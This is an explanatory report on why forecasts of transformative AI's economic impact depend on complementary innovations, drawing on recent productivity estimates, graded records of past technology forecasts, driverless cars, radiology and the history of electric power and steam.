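# Forecasting the impact of transformative AI when it depends on many complementary innovations

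## What complements are and why a forecast of AI's abilities is not a forecast of its impact

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether and when it arrives depends on what AI systems can do and also on their complements, which are the equipment, skills, company procedures, laws and further inventions that make a technology more useful. The laser, for instance, became far more useful to telephone companies once they had fibre-optic cable to carry its light. Economists have studied complements for decades, mostly through the histories of steam, electricity and computers. Anyone forecasting the effects of AI now has to account for them too.

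By late 2026 AI's abilities were far ahead of its measured effect on the economy. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he had found it working with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

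Eleven days earlier the economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, had estimated that building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock-market boom that came with it. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imported machines, and imports add nothing directly to US GDP. The 0.3% measures the effect of this spending on demand and leaves out whatever people gain by using AI. Furman believes that a small gain from use has begun to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, a companion set of simulations, Furman also cautions that the Fed's model tends to show small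 responses, partly because its parameters come from calm periods.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists on the Federal Reserve Board's staff, came to a similar view of productivity in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They did most of their analysis in June and found that AI had so far had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth, with most firms using it lightly or not at all. They still think large and persistent effects are likely eventually. Theorems aren't sold, so comparing a proof with GDP is loose, but models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can also do a good deal of paid work, and little of that had yet shown up in the national accounts.

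### Complements, substitutes and two kinds of forecast

A car is worth more to a household with paved roads around it, and less to one with a fast train on the same route. The roads are a complement to the car and the train is a substitute for it. To put this exactly, write V(t, c) for the value people get, where t is 1 if they have the technology and 0 if they do not, and c is 1 or 0 in the same way for the other thing. The other thing is a complement when

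V(1,1) − V(0,1) > V(1,0) − V(0,0)

which is to say that the technology adds more in its presence than in its absence. For a substitute the inequality points the other way. Suppose a car saves a farmer ten minutes a trip on a dirt track and forty on a paved road. The extra thirty minutes come from having both, and there is no sensible way to credit them to the car alone or the road alone.

Rearranging the inequality gives V(1,1) − V(1,0) > V(0,1) − V(0,0), so the car also makes the road more valuable, and a district with many cars has more reason to pave. Complements differ in how much is lost without them. The car still saves ten minutes on a dirt track, but it saves none without fuel. When a task is necessary in the way fuel is, and also scarce, economists call it a weak link.

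A capability forecast covers what AI systems will be able to do, for example that by some year a model will finish software work that takes an engineer a month. An impact forecast covers what will change in the world as a result, such as output, jobs, health or security. In July 2026, Furman forecast that growth in US output per hour would rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well short of the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (quoted in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). Output per hour doubles in about 28 years at 2.5% and in about seven at 10%. Two people could agree about what every model due in the next few years will be able to do and still disagree about which growth rate to expect. Furman added that people so far use only a small part of what the models can do. If he is right, impact could go on rising for years even if the models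 stopped improving.

Output per hour is an ambiguous measure because it rises whenever firms give each worker more machinery. Total factor productivity accounts for this by measuring output relative to the combined labour and capital used to make it. The distinction matters during an investment boom. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. He estimated that total factor productivity fell in 2026, meaning that the same equipment and workers were producing less. Furman was more generous, but still credited AI with only perhaps half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019.

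### The chain from capability to impact

Several steps separate a model that can do a task from a change in how people live, and a missing complement can delay any of them.

1. A model can do the task. Even this much takes more than a clever algorithm. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?*, divide any AI system into algorithms, computing power, data and what they call domain structure, meaning the setting of the problem and the actions open to the system. Data is the complement most obviously at risk here, since many trades keep no written record from which a model could learn.

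2. A usable product exists. The complement that can be missing is an interface. Before late 2022 people reached the models of the company OpenAI through Python programs or a website built for experimenting. ChatGPT put a conversation in front of them, and Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, treat that interface as an innovation in its own right, which the underlying model prompted.

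3. People adopt it. Here the gap may be permission, if a regulator has not approved the use or a firm's lawyers will not. The same article cites a US Census Bureau survey in which roughly 17% of firms used AI in March 2026. Among workers, half had used it on the job by the end of 2025, but only 13% did so daily.

4. They reorganise work around it. Someone has to find out which jobs, checks and meetings the new tool makes pointless, and managers who know how to do this are scarce. Furman sorts firms into those that have hired people to work out how to use AI and so far have only the extra hours to show for it, the majority that have not really deployed it, and perhaps 10% that have learned how to gain from it.

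5. Output or welfare changes. Faster work at one stage needs room at the next. If software reads scans in half the time, patients do better only if there are enough surgeons and operating theatres to treat what it finds.

AI can produce good results early in the chain and none at the end. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) collects field studies in which call-centre staff became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks 56% faster. It also cites a McKinsey survey from the same year, in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Both findings can be right, because the studies measured individual people on chosen tasks and the survey covered whole companies. All of these figures come from models that are now old, so there is reason to expect better results from newer ones, but better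 models alone do not address the fourth and fifth steps.

Many of the complements needed to check the Riemann proof already existed in mathematics. No referee could have read its 17 million lines, but the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day after its release. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis long before, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several independent programs checked the logic. Mathematicians had spent years building these tools for their own purposes before a proof of this size existed. Few other fields have anything comparable. A hospital, for example, cannot run a proposed treatment through a checker overnight to learn whether it works. Even in mathematics, someone still has to explain the ideas in the proof to the people who would build on them.

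The main dispute in this area is how much weight to give the later steps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's impact will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They attribute to many heads of AI companies the opposing view that superintelligence will simply remove bottlenecks, the complements or tasks that limit the impact at a given moment. The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which classes AI with electricity and the internet. They call those technologies both "transformative" and "normal", so their threshold for "transformative" is lower than the industrial revolution. Both camps could accept the five steps above, but they disagree about whether a sufficiently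 able AI could supply the missing complements itself.

### General-purpose technologies and the problem of who moves first

Economists use the term "general-purpose technology" for a technology whose value depends heavily on what others build around it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined it in 1995 by three features, which Vannuccini and Prytkova restate: a wide range of industries can use the technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

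Each feature affects how long the gains last. Baily and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, compare the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electric current. Better light made nearly every workplace somewhat more productive, but once everyone had bulbs, the direct gains stopped and growth fell back to its old rate. The dynamo let factory owners rearrange their buildings and machinery, and each rearrangement brought a further gain, so growth stayed higher for longer. Continued improvement in the core technology also prolongs growth, because the level of productivity that firms are moving towards keeps rising.

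Most of the further inventions come from users, who develop new processes, software, job designs and products to make a technology useful. This work is called co-invention. It creates an incentive problem because the technology's maker earns more from improving it if users have already built things around it, while users gain more from building if the technology is already good. As with the car and the road, each investment raises the return on the other, but here a different party pays for each.

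Suppose, for illustration, that investing costs the maker 2 and the users 2, and that each side receives 5 if both invest and nothing otherwise. Each side gains 3 if both invest, but a side that invests alone loses 2. Neither side has a reason to invest if the other waits, or to wait if the other invests, so "everybody invests" and "everybody waits" are both stable outcomes for the same technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova describe the resulting virtuous and vicious cycles, in which progress on one side encourages progress on the other, or delay encourages delay. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg found that even when both sides invest, they tend to invest too little, because each pays all of its own costs but keeps only part of the joint gain. And when one industry's demand leads the maker to improve the technology, the other industries that use it benefit without having paid.

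A forecaster cannot tell from a technology's abilities alone which of the two outcomes will follow. AI's makers are already investing heavily. Furman puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, some 2.5% of GDP. Users are lagging, with good reason, because a process designed around this year's model may need redoing for the next. If they hold back for long enough, investors may lose patience, and the makers' spending could shrink before the co-invention happens.

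Researchers disagree about whether AI belongs in this category. Baily and colleagues found in 2026 "suggestive evidence" that generative AI has all three features. Five years earlier, Vannuccini and Prytkova had argued that the label was premature and probably wrong, and that AI is better understood as a large technical system, closer to an infrastructure than to a single invention. Part of their case was that each AI program was tied to one task, which is not true of the general-purpose language models developed since. Their other point, that chip makers, data suppliers, regulators and buyers each move at their own pace, still holds, and a forecast that treats AI as one object with one rate of progress will miss it.

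### Four kinds of complement

This report sorts complements into four kinds because the kinds arrive at different speeds and for different reasons.

Further inventions include interfaces such as ChatGPT and the software that connects a robot's sensors and joints to a model. Physical plant means chips, data centres, power supply, laboratories and factories. More spending increases the supply of these fairly directly, though with limits. Carollo and colleagues note that memory chip prices have climbed as data centres compete for them. Skills and organisation cover what workers know and how firms arrange their work. Baily and colleagues trace one old example, the joint-stock company, to the three-masted sailing ship, because long trading voyages needed a new way to raise money. Rules and trust are the laws, standards, liability arrangements and methods of checking that allow people to rely on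 a result. Baily and colleagues report regulation among the barriers in their case studies of health care, finance, electricity and the information industry.

These categories of complements overlap. Lean's proof checkers, for example, are an invention used to create trust. The categories are still useful for describing the present boom, in which most of the visible spending has gone into buildings and equipment, while Furman's account of firms suggests that the shortage is mostly of organisational complements.

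A forecaster needs to estimate both when AI's complements will be ready and how much people will gain from AI while some are still missing. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* presents a growth model in which people gain very little in the meantime. Each new general-purpose technology sets off investment in complementary inputs, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during that phase, and growth begins in earnest only when enough of the inputs exist. If AI follows that pattern, its impact depends almost entirely on when enough complements are in place. If it is more like the car on the dirt track, useful from the start and more useful later, a late complement matters much less.

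## How past technology forecasts went wrong, and how often missing complements were the reason

If AI's impact has to wait for complementary innovations, the same should hold for earlier technologies, and old forecasts offer a way to check. A popular explanation for failed forecasts is that people follow a single invention, while its effect depends on several other things being ready at once. The best example of this, the laser, comes from Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

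### The laser and the optical fibre

Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that the patent lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light waves had never mattered to communications, so they thought the invention had little to do with the company's business. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic cable to combine lasers with optical fibre, which opened in 1988, could carry 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

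Optical fibre existed when physicists built the first lasers in the early 1960s, but it was far too primitive for telephone calls. Rosenberg mentions an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, that does not discuss fibre at all. The lawyers were nearly right about the laser's value without fibre. To do better, they would have had to foresee a large improvement in fibre and think of combining it with the laser.

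Their forecast was too low. Forecasters expect too little when they overlook a complement that is on its way, and too much too soon when they don't notice that a complement is needed and nobody has yet supplied it. Today people mostly bring up complements to argue that a forecast is too early. Rosenberg's example of expecting too much too soon is the PET scanner, which measures how organs are working, whereas older scanners show their anatomy. In 1996 hospitals had the machines, but doctors still struggled to turn the measurements into diagnoses, so a forecast that dated the medical benefit from the scanner's arrival would have been years too early.

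Forecasters can also mistake a complement for a substitute and get even the direction of change wrong. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies the history of technology, writes that supporters and opponents of the early railways agreed that trains would do away with horses. But horses were still needed to carry goods to the station, and their number in Britain did not peak until 1905. He thinks forecasters make the same mistake when they predict that better communications will reduce travel, since the two have grown together for about two centuries.

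### Improvements that nobody expected

Rosenberg distinguished missing complements from another cause of error, in which the invention itself improves much more than anyone expects. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against slightly over one pound for existing engines, and dismissed the idea as impractical. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The committee could have avoided this mistake without knowing anything about other industries, because it misjudged the turbine itself.

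The early computer is harder to classify. In the late 1940s, Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, saw no large market for computers. The leading one contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Rosenberg first treats Watson's view as a failure to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. He later says a main reason for the low forecasts was that nobody had yet put transistors into computers, and he classes the transistor as a complement. Both descriptions are fair, because an engineer would see the transistor as a separate invention that the computer needed and a customer would see it as an improvement to the computer. The same problem arises with AI, because a cheaper chip is a complement to an algorithm but an improvement to the system that a customer pays for. Any count of forecasts that failed because complements were missing therefore depends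 partly on what the counter includes in the technology.

Rosenberg also lists causes that have little to do with either. Marconi expected his radio to carry private messages to ships, and it was David Sarnoff, later the head of the broadcaster RCA, who saw that it could bring news and music into every home. Concorde was a technical success but lost a great deal of money. Old technologies also improve in response to new ones. In the decades after iron steamships appeared, shipbuilders improved wooden sailing ships so much that they needed only a third of the crew.

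Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal", and he chose his cases from innovations that turned out to be enormously important, so early forecasts about them were bound to look too low. In a reply printed with the paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions, and he added some that were too optimistic, such as the common belief in the 1950s that space travel would be routine by the end of the century. To learn how often forecasts fail, and in which direction, someone has to collect them without first looking at how they turned out.

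### What happened when researchers graded whole lists

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to score each forecast independently from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). He counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The futurist Andy Hines later went through the same list himself and got a similar result.

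Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. He also warns that 45% is hard to interpret as a measure of skill, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same items. Some items were also so vague ("new techniques for keeping physically fit") that the judges disagreed about whether they had happened.

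About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields, which included health, transport and defence. Albright attributes this to computing's steady trend of rising capability and falling cost, which was already under way in 1967 and which a forecaster could extend. He adds that falling costs let more people experiment and contribute ideas. If so, computing was predictable partly because cheap machines led more people to develop complements. Still, one of the best-rated items, "Pervasive business use of computers", was a forecast about use, and someone could get it right while being quite wrong about how computers would affect output.

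A larger project began at the US Department of Defense to find out which forecasting methods to trust. Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, led the 2012 report, which New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, kept the 2,092 that were specific enough to check, and established what had happened for 1,055 of them. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend did better than those that relied on opinion, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess.

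*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Shannon Fye and colleagues, 2013) comes from the same research programme, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Of the nine attributes tested for each forecast, only its method and how far ahead it looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, and asking experts was best at predicting whether it would. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

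That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that missing complements are the usual problem. It seems to count against the idea because forecasters who forget complements should mostly predict dates that are too early. The reason it is weak is easiest to see in a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which covers population, energy and the economy as well as technology and uses the statistical tests from the earlier work. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. Of the 423 forecasts she analysed, 152 succeeded, or about 36%, and she estimated that random guesses would have scored 21%.

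Mullins also found that events came early about as often as they came late. However, she could measure timing errors only for events that had happened, which was 236 of the 423. The other 187 have no date. Some of these predicted that a state of affairs would continue, and her team did not look for a date for those. The rest had not come true, and a forecast of something that never happens is too optimistic. The forecasts could therefore still have been quite optimistic overall, even though the events that did occur were early about as often as late.

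The follow-up also gives some support to the view that impact is harder to forecast than capability. Forecasts about the economy were correct 18% of the time, the lowest rate of the six subjects, compared with 37% for technology. But over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did badly in general, and Mullins says she would need a bigger sample to tell whether the economy is harder to predict or people just used poorer methods on it.

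None of these studies recorded why each forecast missed. Mullins's rules removed the most useful cases, because they excluded any forecast of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as unverifiable, and a forecast that names the complement it depends on would often take that form. The closest measure to a count of complements in any of the studies is the complexity of the technology, one of nine attributes in the defence project, and it had no significant effect. That is slight evidence against the complements explanation, though a complicated device may need fewer outside complements than a simple one. Open Philanthropy paid for the follow-up, and its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that the follow-up's results were difficult to learn from.

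Muehlhauser lists the four forecasts that Albright's judges rated worst, and only one looks like a case of missing complements. Two were about human hibernation, which nobody knows how to do. A third was cheap and reasonably effective missile defence, which the technology also failed to deliver. The fourth was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The bombs worked and could move earth, but the public did not want the fallout. Four items are too few to give a rate, and the worst failures may differ from the ordinary ones, but they suggest that many forecasts fail because the technology itself cannot be made.

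The programmer Dan Luu is one of the few people grading past forecasts who explains why they failed. He checked predictions by well-known futurists and scored Michio Kaku at 3% and Ray Kurzweil at 7%, far below the accuracy Kurzweil claims for himself. Luu blames shallow knowledge of the subject and a tendency to extend trends for too long. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that computer performance would grow at an ever faster rate when chip engineers already expected the opposite. The 1940 turbine committee erred in the other direction, expecting too little improvement. Missing complements are not among Luu's main reasons, although someone with deep knowledge of a field would presumably know what else an invention needs.

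The claim that forecasts usually fail because several complements have to arrive together is plausible and well illustrated, but nobody has measured it. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression that futurists have been much better at foreseeing what will be technically possible than at predicting when it will happen, which products people will buy, or how society will change. He says that this is only an impression and that a proper survey would be expensive.

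### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars are recent enough that their causes of error can be examined one at a time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built and sold robots for decades, made predictions with dates attached on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. He also tracks twenty forecasts by industry executives, which he compiled in 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reports that eighteen of these had come due and none had come true, even late. The executives had products to promote, so their record is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

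Brooks grades forecasts of self-driving cars against what people meant at the time, which was a car that needs no human control, and often one that a family could own. By the end of 2025, Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, had come close to this. It was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in five US cities, with an estimated 1,800 cars that August, and had promised five more cities in 2026. Brooks himself had forecast that no service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere they liked, even in part of one big city, before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like that, and that it arrived eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't give it full marks because its cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. This matters for the economics, even if a passenger might think it a technicality, because removing the driver was meant to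 save the driver's wages.

The AI in self-driving cars did fall short. The companies do not publish how often their cars need human help, but Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. Better laws or roads would not have helped in November 2025, when a Waymo outside Brooks's house tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load hanging off the back. Brooks stopped the car by walking toward it until it reversed. He thinks any human driver would have seen the problem and turned round, and he infers that someone at Waymo eventually told the car where to go.

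Complements were missing as well, above all rules and trust. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that was first to run a regular driverless service in San Francisco, was not fully open about its safety problems, including an incident in which a car dragged an injured pedestrian. GM suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets because the cars caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and occasionally injured people. Those complaints were partly about the driving, so the AI's limits contributed to the loss of permission.

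A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how hard it is to tell whether a failure was due to a missing complement or to the technology itself. Drivers are supposed to treat a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic lights fail. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars are built to follow this rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they sometimes request confirmation from a person before they go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. More staff would have fixed the problem, and so would cars that could go without confirmation, which is the remedy Waymo chose. Remote staff are a complement that exists because the AI is not good enough alone.

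On this evidence, the 2017 forecasts for driverless cars failed mainly because the AI wasn't good enough. A car that could handle every situation would have needed fewer helpers and given regulators less reason to intervene. Complements seem to matter more for future expansion, because each new city needs depots, cleaners, tow trucks, permits and fire crews who know how to deal with a driverless car. Waymo says it has already trained more than 25,000 emergency workers.

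### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, a period that ended in the autumn of 2026.

Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than people, and concluded that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists. The second forecast, about impact rather than capability, was wrong. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places and that vacancies were at an all-time high. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told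 the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The capability forecast was at least late. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested a neural network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data and noticeably worse on images from elsewhere, partly because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from and how common pneumonia was there. One could call this a weakness of the AI or a shortage of varied data, which is a complement. Software has improved greatly since then, so the result is better evidence of why the five-year forecast failed than of how the systems of 2026 perform.

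Even software that read scans perfectly would have needed other changes before it could replace radiologists. Mousa found that regulators and insurers were reluctant to approve or pay for software that works without a doctor, so hospitals still needed a radiologist to take responsibility for the result. She also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work that a faster reading tool doesn't do, such as supervising scans and talking to patients and other doctors.

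Hinton's forecast also resembles the one about railways and horses. He treated the software as a substitute for radiologists, but when reading a scan becomes quicker and cheaper, doctors may order more scans, and each one still needs some of a radiologist's attention. Earlier advances in imaging also created more work for specialists, because CT and MRI scanners, as Rosenberg describes, needed years of further research before doctors could reliably interpret the images. Whether AI continues to create work for radiologists depends on how much of the remaining 64% of the job it learns to do, and on whether regulators let it sign the report.

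## Why electric power, steam and computers took decades to raise productivity

Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists within ten years. Earlier technologies needed much longer to change a whole economy. American factories probably first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, but productivity in US manufacturing did not jump until the 1920s. The steam engine took about twice as long to make much difference to productivity in Britain. In 1990 the Stanford economist Paul David compared electric power with the computer, whose effect on productivity had so far disappointed economists. He argued that both needed a long transition in which people rebuilt their workplaces around them. Writers now apply the same argument to AI, so it matters how well it fits the history.

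### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A typical nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

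The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn their existing shafts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. Motors gave clean, steady power, which mattered to printers and clothing makers, and they let a mill draw on a dam some distance away. But large factories with good steam engines had little reason to switch. The complement they lacked was cheap electricity in bulk, because the young electric companies charged a lot for large amounts of current or could not supply it. According to Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs wherever steam was already established. In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove factory machinery.

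During the 1890s some manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors that together turned about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one department while the others kept running, and architects had more freedom in laying out buildings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power with belts. By 1909 electric motors' share of factory power had reached about 25%, and most of the current came from the factories' own generators.

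Engineers called this arrangement group drive, and it typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power was only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the switch saved less than 1% of total cost, too little to justify scrapping a working factory. The larger gains came from reorganising production into specialised shops, which usually required a new building.

The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the shafts were removed. Workers could then place machines in the order in which the work was done, and overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

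Engineers were debating unit drive by 1895, and Devine concludes that it became the usual form of electric drive only after the First World War. Several complements were missing in the meantime:

- **Machine tools.** Manufacturers still built their tools for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models to take a motor, and a textbook of 1928 described building the motor into the machine as no more than a trend.
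- **Suitable motors.** A single motor for a group could be sized for the average load, since the machines rarely all worked hard at once. With unit drive each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran at one speed, which suited factories only once they had adopted more specialised machines.
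- **Purchased power.** The steam turbine and long-distance transmission made large power stations economical. In 1909 factories generated the current for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they bought it for 57%.
- **Know-how.** Architects and engineers had to work out the new design for many kinds of factory in many places, as David explained in a passage that Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and installed them without charge, partly because firms did not gain automatically from having them.

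Even after these arrived, the owner of an old plant often had good reason to wait. Suppose an old factory can make an article for $90 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $75, plus $25 per article to recover the cost of the building and equipment. The owner is better off keeping the old factory, since $90 is less than $100. But someone starting from nothing has to pay for a building either way. If the old design also costs $25 per article to build, the choice is between $115 and $100, and the electric factory is cheaper. David blamed the slow pace of electrification largely on this incentive to keep old plants, and Devine found that power companies sold more easily to firms putting up new buildings than to firms with their own generators.

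### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

Devine gives the following figures for US manufacturing, with the two productivity measures set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

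For forty years manufacturers had needed more and more capital for each unit of output, but in the 1920s the trend reversed. Over that decade they raised output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929, up from 0.2% a year in the decade before.

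Individual factories had gained from electricity much earlier. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers and said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so they probably overstate the gains an ordinary firm could expect. Still, they suggest that a firm that electrified well could benefit before the 1920s, and that national productivity lagged because few firms had done so.

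A rough calculation shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. If every factory had gained 30% in output when it switched to electricity, the 28-percentage-point rise in the electric share between 1909 and 1919 would have added about 8% to output, and the 25-point rise in the 1920s about 7.5%. Productivity would then have grown by a little under 1% a year in both decades, but it barely grew in the first and grew by more than 5% a year in the second.

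The usual answer is that the gains depended on unit drive, which spread later than electric power in general. This is plausible, but nobody collected statistics on how many factories used unit drive. Devine used engineers' debates, textbooks, the design of machine tools and the growth of the power companies to infer when it spread. Industry figures offer some support for the usual answer. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, so the cause must have been widespread. They also found that capital became more productive in the industries that electrified more.

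But they reject a purely technological explanation. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The war and then new laws stopped this, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage in industry, after inflation, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers for longer. Assembly lines like Henry Ford's were also spreading, and the war may have delayed investment that firms then made all at once. Some of these changes complemented electricity. For example, reliable long-term staff were worth more in a plant where one mistake could hold up the whole flow of work. But the end of mass immigration would have pushed employers to save labour even without electricity.

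Britain had a similar but smaller surge. Total factor productivity in its manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. Growth was faster after 1929, while Britain was building most of its national power grid, than from 1924 to 1929. This timing is consistent with electrification raising productivity, but the size of the American surge suggests that something else also contributed there.

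Japan should be a good test because it had less old plant to protect, and many small workshops went straight from hand looms to electric ones. By 1930 its factories had switched to electric power more completely than America's. The economist Ryoshin Minami estimated that productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew 2.2% a year before 1920, 4.3% in the 1920s and 2.2% again in the 1930s. But an older set of estimates by Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before or after. David and Wright prefer Minami's figures, which are adjusted for working hours and for how heavily firms used their equipment, but the conflict between the estimates makes Japan weaker evidence.

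### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, when steam engines were about 1.5% of the country's capital stock (Crafts 2003, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*). Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power.

Crafts estimated how much steam added to economic growth, partly by calculating how much Britain saved as engines became cheaper to run. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.7 million steam horsepower by 1910, so it saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that added only about 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. He also included the effect of having more engines per worker, and did the same for railways. The total contribution was very small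 before 1830 and peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. He puts steam's delay at about 80 years, compared with about 40 for electricity.

These estimates leave out the gains that steam brought indirectly to other industries. Crafts thinks these gains were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed all the main advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. He thinks the gains may have been much larger after 1850. Counting them would probably make the delay look longer.

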